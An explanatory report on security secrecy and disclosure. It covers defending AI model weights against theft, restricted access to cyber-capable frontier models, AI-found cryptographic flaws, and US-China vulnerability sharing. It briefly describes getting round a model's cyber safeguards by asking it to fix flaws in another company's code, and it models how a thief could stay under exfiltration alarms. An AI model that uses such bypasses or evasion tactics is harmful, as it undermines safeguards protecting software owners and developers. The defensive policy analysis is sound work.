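The hardware cap on outgoing data is probably the best example of a defence that an AI developer could make public. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out 10 gigabytes a day, even a fully informed thief needs 200 days to copy them. Publishing the figure might also deter some thieves, since, as Swire noted, attackers who can see a high wall can decide whether it is worth attacking.

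The cap has other limits. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need only 50 days. If the developer keeps copies at five sites, each with its own cap, a thief inside all five could take a fifth of the file from each and finish in 40 days. The most capable states also run operations that last for years, so a 200-day delay may not stop them. The cap gives the developer 200 days to notice the theft, but noticing it depends on alarms.

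Suppose the developer also has an alarm that goes off when more than 5 gigabytes leave in a day. A thief who knows the limit can send 4.9 gigabytes a day and finish in 408 days. One who doesn't might send 1 gigabyte a day, which takes 2,000 days, or might try 8 gigabytes and set off the alarm on the first day.

A random threshold can make an alarm more robust. Suppose the developer draws a new threshold every day, anywhere between zero and 10 gigabytes. A thief who sends 1 gigabyte has a 10 percent chance of setting off the alarm that day. Sending less each day lowers the daily risk but takes more days, so copying two terabytes still sets off 200 alarms on average. The developer could publish this rule without weakening it. However, ordinary traffic would set off alarms at the same rate, one for every 10 gigabytes, and staff would have to recognise stolen weights among legitimate data. A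 fixed threshold would take much less work, but the developer would have to keep it secret.

The same approach can work for decoys, such as fake weight files that alert the staff when someone opens them. A developer could announce that nine out of ten weight files are fake, and the decoys would still work as long as a thief couldn't tell which file is real. But an insider who works with the real file would know, so decoys work better against outsiders.

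| Defence | What a thief gains from knowing about it | What must stay secret | Does it survive disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with no outside connection | Stops looking for an online route | Who carries data and equipment in and out | Yes |
| Hardware cap on outgoing data | Can work out how long copying takes | Little or nothing | Yes |
| Two people must approve access to weights | Knows that one accomplice isn't enough | Their login details, and ideally their names | Yes |
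| Encryption and signed software | Very little | The keys | Yes |
| Random inspections | Very little | The next draw | Yes |
| Staff vetting | Can coach a recruit to pass | What prompts a closer look | Partly |
| Fixed alarm thresholds | Can stay below them | The thresholds | No |
| Decoys | Can avoid them | Which items are fake | No, once the thief can identify them |
| Unfixed gaps | A way in | The list, until the developer has repaired them | No |

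Defences tend to keep working after disclosure if they limit what an intruder can do, and to fail if they depend on surprise. The case for secrecy is clearest for unfixed gaps, as the ten-route example showed. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, compared software flaws disclosed to everyone with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack.

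### What is already public

Much of the general design for protecting weights against states is already public. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. The group's technical side has about a hundred members, including security engineers from frontier developers and specialists from government. The group wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group's mission as giving American laboratories this option, but engineers in China can read the draft too.

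The draft calls for an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Within it, the machines that work directly with the weights are grouped into "weight enclaves", each in a single building. These machines run only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively on them. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, which Thiergart and colleagues intend to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Staff must carry any data above the limit on encrypted physical media, which could make training one model across several sites impractical.

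Thiergart and colleagues let each developer choose its own limit, based on the model's size and the expected threat. They list the exact figures among their open questions. They invite comments from developers, government agencies, data-centre operators and security researchers.

The draft also discusses weaknesses openly. According to the draft, current methods of detecting malicious content in outside data can't stop sophisticated attackers. Some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor, while the standard calls for the AI chip to control them itself. Private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help. These problems affect the whole industry, and a capable state could probably learn of them from product manuals and published research. The draft doesn't list gaps at any particular company.

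The draft divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity and has developers screen staff again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It leaves most other details of staff vetting, including the monitoring techniques and the thresholds that trigger a response, to a separate document. This looks like Kerckhoffs's distinction between system and key. But the draft's reference list gives a web address for the vetting document on the group's own site, so the separation doesn't necessarily keep the details secret. A developer that adopted the framework would be wise to set its own thresholds.

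In August 2026 RAND published its design for secure inference data centres, which are meant for running trained models, not training them. The design relies on data diodes, devices whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction, so an intruder who has studied one still can't reverse it through software. RAND argues that developers could build such a centre today with proven technology. However, its software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people may enter, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Researchers who change their code every day would find it hard to work in such a centre.

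Public discussion of data-centre security can still reveal too much. In July 2026, the American standards agency NIST published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* for comment. The draft covers threats and security gaps in AI data centres generally. NIST warns that it may have to release comments under the Freedom of Information Act, so a company that used one of its own weaknesses as an example could make that weakness public.

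The US government has also declined to share some anti-tamper technology because of its sensitivity, according to an undated proposal for a national AI security programme by IFP, a Washington think tank. Such technology resists or detects attempts to open or alter a device, and an attacker who knew where the sensors were might be able to avoid them. IFP wants the government to help industry adopt more anti-tamper technology.

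Developers usually describe their security in general terms. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced a limit on how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights, but it didn't say what the limit was. IFP criticises Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. It also criticises OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their policies since. When a developer publishes an SL2 target, critics can point out that this level of protection would not stop a criminal syndicate or an insider, but the syndicate can learn this too.

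### What developers may redact

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

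The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, relies more on the regulator. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out details that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. The European AI Office gets access to the fuller documents.

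Both sets of rules let a developer keep its alarm thresholds, decoys and unfixed gaps private. But neither distinguishes these from designs that would still work if disclosed, so a company could cite security to hide a weak design. Swire expected this sort of problem, arguing that companies with monopoly power, and government agencies that face no market test, tend to keep more secret than is good for society. A regulator has a better chance of noticing this under the European rules, while the Californian public has to rely on the developer's description of what it removed.

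### Obscurity as an extra layer

Some security specialists think the case against secrecy has gone too far. Eugene Spafford helped spread the slogan "no security through obscurity" in the 1990s. Writing for CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, he argues that secrecy does provide some security because it makes attackers do more work. Securosis' *What I Really Meant About Security Through Obscurity* similarly argues that obscurity can delay attackers but is too fragile to rely on alone.

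This is a good argument for an AI developer to keep some things secret. In the data-cap example, a secret alarm threshold made a cautious thief take 2,000 days. The defence would still work if the threshold leaked, though less well, because the thief would need 408 days. Even with the alarm switched off, the cap would impose a delay of 200 days.

Secrecy is much less useful when the thief needs only part of the information. Shostack argued that attackers may already know enough without knowing everything, and Swire replied that, to the extent that this is true, there is less reason to withhold the rest. A developer may also not notice that a secret has leaked. If a thief has copied the alarm settings, the alarms will look normal throughout the theft. Changing thresholds and decoys on a schedule, without waiting for evidence of a leak, would limit the damage, though Kerckhoffs's warning about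 long campaigns also applies here.

Spafford thinks the trouble starts when owners learn of a flaw and try to suppress it indefinitely. Anderson gives several examples from his own work. In February 2003 Citibank obtained a court order against reporting flaws in cash-machine systems that he and two colleagues had disclosed at a trial. They had published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000 times. Another time, Anderson's team gave a manufacturer time to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame.

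Long obscurity can leave a product's flaws undiscovered, as it did with the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. Few people outside the payment industry had taken notice of them in some 20 years of use. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

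## Why are AI tools and findings for cyber defence restricted?

The flaws in the banks' PIN processors lasted so long partly because few people had the skill and the interest to look for them. AI models now give much of that skill to anyone who can run them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a new frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and instead offered it to selected organisations to help them repair their software before attackers had anything as good.

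### The same search serves both sides

One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The maintainers have since fixed all of these flaws.

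An attacker would have wanted the same list of flaws. Attackers and defenders use the model in the same way and differ only in what they do with the results. The model reads the code, looks for a way to make it misbehave and then writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. Defenders need the exploit too, because it shows that the flaw is real and how much damage it could do.

This makes it very hard to write a filter that stops only attackers. In June 2026 the US government objected to a method of getting round the safeguards on a later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that defenders do this every day, which is true, but someone who submits another company's code gets a list of that company's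 weaknesses. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 had also claimed to be testing defences. Because the request shows so little about the user's intent, developers check who is making it.

Tests outside Anthropic suggest that Mythos Preview was a real advance, at least in exploiting flaws. According to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Mythos Preview also came first on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of how well models write exploits, though Anthropic had supported the development of both. Mozilla's results suggest a large gain in finding flaws too. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's previous best model.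 But these were different versions of the browser, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

### Finding, fixing and installing

A flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix. Suppose a defender's model finds one today, the maintainer writes a fix in two weeks, and a hospital installs it 45 days later. If attackers get an equally good model today, they have up to 59 days to break in. If they get it in six months, the hospital will have fixed the flaw about four months earlier. A hospital that updates its machines once a year may still be vulnerable then, so the six-month delay may not protect it.

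The fix also creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. They can do this without an advanced model, so the hospital in the example is exposed for the whole 45 days, however tightly the developer controls its model. Finders therefore usually keep the details private for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner.

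Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to fix on average, but most had not been fixed by 22 May. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and the model estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, or one in seven. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

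Anthropic expected the number of fixes to rise, since many of the 90-day periods were still running, and thought it had missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. It also acknowledged a shortage of labour. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. Attackers would not have faced this delay if they had received the model at the same time, since they need only one flaw that works.

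The head start is short. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months. CyberScoop reported that the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expected such abilities to be broadly available within the year despite the restrictions.

### Who may use the strongest models

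Glasswing began with eleven partners besides Anthropic, all headquartered in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, which it did not name, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of private lobbying by organisations that wanted to join.

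Anthropic then offered one of its strongest models to the public and another to approved users. The public model, Fable 5, launched on 9 June with safeguards that blocked much cyber work, including some legitimate work. Mythos 5, for approved users, had fewer restrictions. A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models this capable. It evidently decided that Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, though it conceded that someone would probably find a way around them eventually.

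OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admitted more people from the start than Anthropic's. It gives verified users more help with security work than the public gets. Neowin contrasted the few companies Anthropic selected with OpenAI's thousands of developers. OpenAI reserved a more specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for defenders of critical infrastructure. In September it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers at first.

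Since October 2026, Anthropic has let security workers apply for three levels of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Glasswing's members move to the highest level.

| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
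| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised practice attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and confirm certain security measures, which include background checks at the two higher levels. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access also has to show a record of real work, such as a recent credit for reporting a flaw. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

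These conditions contain no rule about nationality, but applicants need a Claude account, and Anthropic does not offer its service to users in China. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* adds that Anthropic can ban accounts that connect from unsupported places. A hospital in Shanghai would therefore be excluded before anyone read its application. This fits Anthropic's stated purpose for Glasswing. Anthropic listed China among the states behind attacks on infrastructure and argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". In its answer to the distillation advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called such geographic restrictions unfair.

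Even if invited to join Anthropic's programme, a Chinese power company might decline. It would have to send its code to an American developer that works closely with the American government, and the model's answers would list the gaps in the company's defences. Anthropic normally keeps all participants' data to look for misuse. An American utility would have the same reason to refuse a Chinese service.

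### Washington's limits in June 2026

Until June, the developers had mostly chosen their own users. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company said the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions an alleged link to China but calls its role unclear. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

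The government also limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI confirmed that it began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told officials who they were. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), an Associated Press story of 26 June, went further and described the customers as approved by the administration. According to Fortune (2026), the aim was to keep advanced hacking abilities from criminals and hostile states.

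The limit lasted about two weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials agreed to a public launch on 9 July after more tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI had complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it "keeps the best tools from users". That effect had been broad under the June order against Anthropic, when, for almost three weeks, hospitals in the United States and allied countries had no more access to Fable 5 than hospitals in China.

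### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Developers also have to decide what to do with the flaws their models find. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes two results in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected a system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers without giving attackers a way to break into one.

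On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two post-quantum algorithms, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the mathematics behind these algorithms may be weaker than experts thought, but not by enough that people should stop using them.

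The discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December were different, because they affect cryptography in use today. The companies had already told the US government. On 2 December the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some systems in use, and it urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Some companies had received a private briefing. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been told of something serious and couldn't yet give all the details (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

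Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had heard from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. His confirmation is the best outside support for the companies' account, although the NCSC is a close ally of the NSA. Nobody has reported a similar briefing for Beijing.

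Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they were the source, but they still did not name the algorithms. Johnson points out that neither the companies nor the US government has explained whether the discoveries break any algorithm completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it. The companies have restricted access to the findings and added safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop similar attacks. They have also tightened security around their most capable models, which is sensible because someone who stole the right model might be able to repeat the discovery.

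The silence caused problems. Johnson describes a week of rumours that common encryption had collapsed and that banks had only days or weeks left. The silence also left organisations unable to tell which of their systems to replace first. Prince advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two methods behind most secure web traffic, could be at risk, which for a bank includes a very large number of systems.

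### Sharing a remedy without the weakness

NIST had already published the remedy, its post-quantum standards, for anyone to use, and a bank in Shanghai or São Paulo can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with the old algorithms. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies promised to help organisations and governments switch across the internet. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the improvement without doing anything.

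This separation is unusually easy in cryptography because users replace the whole algorithm. A software fix changes only a few lines, which shows attackers where to look, but the finder can still withhold some details for a while. For flaws without a fix, Anthropic published hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from its private reports. Nobody can practically reconstruct a report from its hash, so publishing the hash doesn't reveal how to exploit the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check that it matches the hash and was therefore written before the hash was published. Finders can also give selected defenders the details early, as Microsoft does in its early-warning programme for security companies, but they then have to trust every recipient.

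The NSA warns that some devices have cryptography built into their hardware, so changing algorithms may mean replacing the device. It also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. New encryption can't protect messages that someone has already copied, whether they belong to the Chinese government or the American one.

A rival also has to decide whether to believe the warning. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and China accuses it of hacking Chinese institutions. A Chinese bank might reasonably be suspicious if the NSA advised it to abandon its current encryption over a flaw the agency won't name. The bank's own cryptographers can test the replacement, since both the standards and Anthropic's November attack are public, but they would have to find the alleged weakness in the old algorithms themselves.

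### Who is left exposed?

Leaving rivals out of the schemes does limited harm when the software is used by everyone, because Anthropic could hardly protect its own partners without protecting most other users too. A Chinese hospital that runs Linux gets the Linux fixes in its next update, even though it could never have joined Glasswing. Users also get fixes this way for wolfSSL, a cryptographic library on billions of devices, in which Mythos Preview found a flaw that would have let attackers create convincing fake bank websites.

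Fixes to shared code don't help with software that only one hospital or bank uses. The owner of that software needs a good tool of its own, and Anthropic's figures suggest that having one makes a large difference. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a product that scans a company's own code, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers had fixed only 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The comparison is rough, since the 2,100 may include many minor flaws, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies repairing their own code. The product used a publicly available model, so even a bank without access to Mythos could do a good deal to secure its own software, provided it was in a country where Anthropic does business.

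The early schemes also had far fewer places than were needed. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had them. Its October programme is open to far more, but still not to defenders in China. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Hospitals and water plants were among those at risk, and those in countries without access have the same few months to prepare.

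Anthropic could admit such places more easily in third countries than in a rival state. It can check a Brazilian hospital's registration and ask Brazilian authorities about it. In China it would have to rely on a government that it regards as a possible attacker, and an intelligence service could apply in a hospital's name. The case for keeping the most capable models from Chinese applicants is therefore fairly strong while comparable models are rare, but it weakens as they spread.

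Open-source maintainers lack time more than they lack access to AI tools. They could apply to use Mythos Preview from the start, and in August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help them. Many maintainers are volunteers who already receive more reports than they can handle, including many poor ones generated with AI. If thousands more users searched the same code and reported what they found, the maintainers would fall further behind unless those users also wrote and tested the fixes.

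## What happened when software flaws were disclosed across the US-China divide?

Chinese researchers were reporting flaws to foreign software makers long before AI models could find them. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, cite earlier research showing that China is a significant source of the world's flaw reports. American companies have also sent flaw details to Chinese security firms. These exchanges are a practical test of whether knowledge meant for defenders stays with defenders.

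### From discovery to fix

Most such reports go through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software maker privately and publishes the flaw only after there has been time for a fix. It usually works like this:

1. The finder sends the maker a private report, often with proof-of-concept code that triggers the flaw. Some finders go through an intermediary, such as the security company Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative.
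2. The maker checks the report, judges how serious the flaw is and writes a fix.
3. Before releasing the fix, the maker may warn selected security companies.
4. The maker publishes the fix. One of nearly 300 authorised organisations gives the flaw a CVE number, a public label that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
5. Users install the fix, and the finder may publish the details.

The third step is the riskiest. An antivirus company that hears of a flaw a few days early can have a detection rule ready when the fix comes out, which protects customers who are slow to update. But the warning could leak from any company that gets it.

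### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft set up its Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 to give security companies advance notice of software flaws. By 2025 it had about 100 members, including at least a dozen from China.

The best-documented leak came in 2012. A researcher, Luigi Auriemma, had found a critical flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely and reported it through the Zero Day Initiative. Proof-of-concept code leaked two days after Microsoft's fix, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Partner May Have Leaked Windows Exploit* (2012). Infosecurity Magazine reported that the code, which turned up on a Chinese site, contained a packet of data Auriemma had written for his report. Microsoft said the code appeared to match what it had sent to members of MAPP, its vulnerability-sharing group. In May, Microsoft named the Chinese company Hangzhou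 DPTech Technologies as the source and expelled it from the group, as eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* reported.

Auriemma's packet is strong evidence that the code came from someone with access to his report. The link to DPTech rests on Microsoft's own investigation. Microsoft accused the company of breaking a confidentiality agreement, which is much less serious than spying for the Chinese government.

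The later cases are weaker. In 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, around the world. Microsoft blamed a Chinese espionage group called Hafnium. *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reports that Microsoft also suspected at least two Chinese MAPP members of leaking the flaws, but doesn't name them.

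In July 2025 hackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The victims included the US agency that designs and maintains nuclear weapons. Microsoft again blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), the attacks affected only servers that customers ran themselves, and one group used them to deploy ransomware.

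Suspicion fell on MAPP because its members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and the first known attacks also came on 7 July. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative called a leak from a member "the likeliest scenario" in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The thirteen days between the first notice and the first attack would have been enough time to build an exploit. But the hackers could also have found the flaws themselves or learned of them from someone else. Microsoft said only that it had "multiple working theories".

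### The limits of 2025

Microsoft restricted its Chinese members that same month, though it had not publicly established that any of them had leaked the SharePoint flaws. It stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. These members would instead get a general written description, which Microsoft's spokesperson said would arrive at the same time as the fix. Microsoft's current terms for the programme allow six hours' notice before the fix.

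| MAPP tier | Notice before the monthly update | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, general information only | Members with a legal duty to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | New members without such a duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced members that share data on threats |

A fourth tier, by invitation, is for trusted members who test Microsoft's guidance. It too excludes companies with a reporting duty.

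A Chinese antivirus company therefore has six hours to prepare a defence, without sample code, while an American competitor may have five days. Its customers, including any American companies, may be less safe. If a Chinese member did leak the SharePoint flaws, the restriction closes a serious security gap. If none did, those customers may be less safe because of a leak that happened somewhere else.

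From at least 2003, Microsoft let the Chinese government examine its source code to show that Windows had no backdoors. In 2025 it confirmed that it had closed the centres in China where officials viewed the code, and said nobody had visited one since 2019.

### China's 2021 rules

The reporting duty that worries Microsoft comes from rules that three Chinese agencies issued in July 2021, effective that September. Much of what the rules require is ordinary coordinated disclosure. Makers must keep a channel open for reports, fix flaws promptly and tell users how to protect themselves. Researchers may not publish a flaw before it is fixed unless they have agreed this with the maker and the authorities.

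The rules also require a maker to report any flaw in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not give unpublished flaw details to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai may therefore tell Microsoft about an unpublished Windows flaw, but not CISA or an American antivirus company that protects Windows users.

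Lawyers and journalists disagree about who must report a flaw. Claims Journal applies the two-day deadline to any company or researcher that finds one. Duan and Xie (2021), two lawyers at a Chinese firm, say in their guide *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* that makers must report, while other organisations and individuals are only encouraged to. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, extends the duty to network operators. Even on the narrower reading, a researcher who tells a maker subject to the rules about a flaw triggers the maker's deadline. Cary and Del Rosso say the rules cover foreign companies doing business in China, and Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* warns that US export licensing can make the deadline hard to meet.

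The Chinese government has defensive reasons for wanting the reports. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* describes a concern that foreign adversaries will use flaws against China, and a wish to fix them quickly. The concern is reasonable given the NSA's operation inside Huawei's servers. But a government database of unfixed flaws is also a target. Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws, warned in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* that if Western governments copied the requirement, they would create a "treasure trove" for their adversaries to steal.

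### Do the reports reach intelligence services?

Part of the route is documented. The rules require the industry ministry to share its reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs its own flaw database and shares the contents with partner organisations. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another partner is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso connect to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

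The evidence that Chinese hackers use these reports is indirect. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future concluded from publication dates that the Ministry of State Security was probably holding back serious flaws so that its hackers could use them first. That study concerned a different database, which the ministry runs itself, and came four years before the new rules. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the rules a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data.

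CNCERT/CC's database of flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, also has a gap. It listed a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had passed its reports to the makers, they should have released fixes and the flaws should have appeared. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was submitting flaws in its own products but getting no reports from the ministry. This is consistent with the security services keeping flaws for themselves, but a badly run bureaucracy could produce the same result, and Cary and Del Rosso think there probably were bureaucratic problems.

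Chinese intelligence also gets software flaws in ways that don't depend on the 2021 rules. In 2023, 151 security companies were partners of the security ministry's own database, and their membership terms required them to supply a combined total of at least 1,955 flaws a year. Cary and Del Rosso judge that the ministry "almost certainly" evaluates these flaws for use in attacks. According to Lawfare, staff at i-SOON, a Chinese hacking contractor, believed that exploits from a national hacking contest reached contractors through provincial security agencies.

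Cary and Del Rosso doubt that mandatory reporting helps defence much, because makers took only nine days on average to fix a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. A maker that reports a flaw on the second day and releases its fix on the ninth gives the government a week's notice. They seem too pessimistic, since MAPP members build protections in five days or less. They also accept that the industry ministry's database could help Chinese security companies detect attacks before a fix exists, if those companies can see the reports. But an intelligence service could use the same week just as well to write an exploit.

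### Log4j

An early test of the rules came in November 2021, when Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that a very large number of software products use to keep records of events. Chen followed the industry norm of telling the maker first and reported the flaw on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j.

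China's industry ministry learned of the Log4j flaw from a third party on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months for failing to report the flaw in time. The next day, Alibaba admitted that it had been slow and said it had not realised how serious the flaw was, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Admits It Was Slow to Report Software Bug After Beijing Rebuke*.

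It isn't clear that Alibaba broke the rules. Apache made Log4j, so on Duan and Xie's reading Alibaba didn't have to tell the ministry. South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* likewise describes the law as encouraging companies to tell the government first. The duty to report may still have applied if Alibaba's own products contained Log4j. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the suspension that researchers must report flaws in other companies' software too. The ministry could suspend its partnership with Alibaba without proving an offence, and other Chinese companies could see that it did so after Alibaba told only Apache.

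If Alibaba had told the ministry within two days of telling Apache, Chinese officials would have known about the flaw 13 days earlier. They could have used the time to protect Chinese networks or to attack foreign ones. The suspension gave Chinese engineers a reason to tell the government about a flaw before they are sure how serious it is. It didn't punish Alibaba for helping foreigners, since Apache would have received the same report either way.

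### When Washington keeps a flaw

The US government also keeps some flaws secret. Under its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, federal agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw, so that the maker can fix it, or keep it for use against adversaries. The process was classified until the White House published a charter in 2017. Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process* reports that the National Security Council, which advises the president, oversees the decisions.

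Keeping a flaw secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed, including Americans. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world using an attack tool that the NSA had built and thieves had leaked. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws.

The main difference from China is how the government obtains software flaws. American agencies find or buy them, and no US law makes companies or researchers submit them to the public CVE system, let alone to an intelligence agency. The Chinese rules cover even flaws that companies found for their own defence. An American software maker can therefore discuss a flaw with a researcher without telling its government, while a maker covered by the Chinese rules must by law report it within two days.

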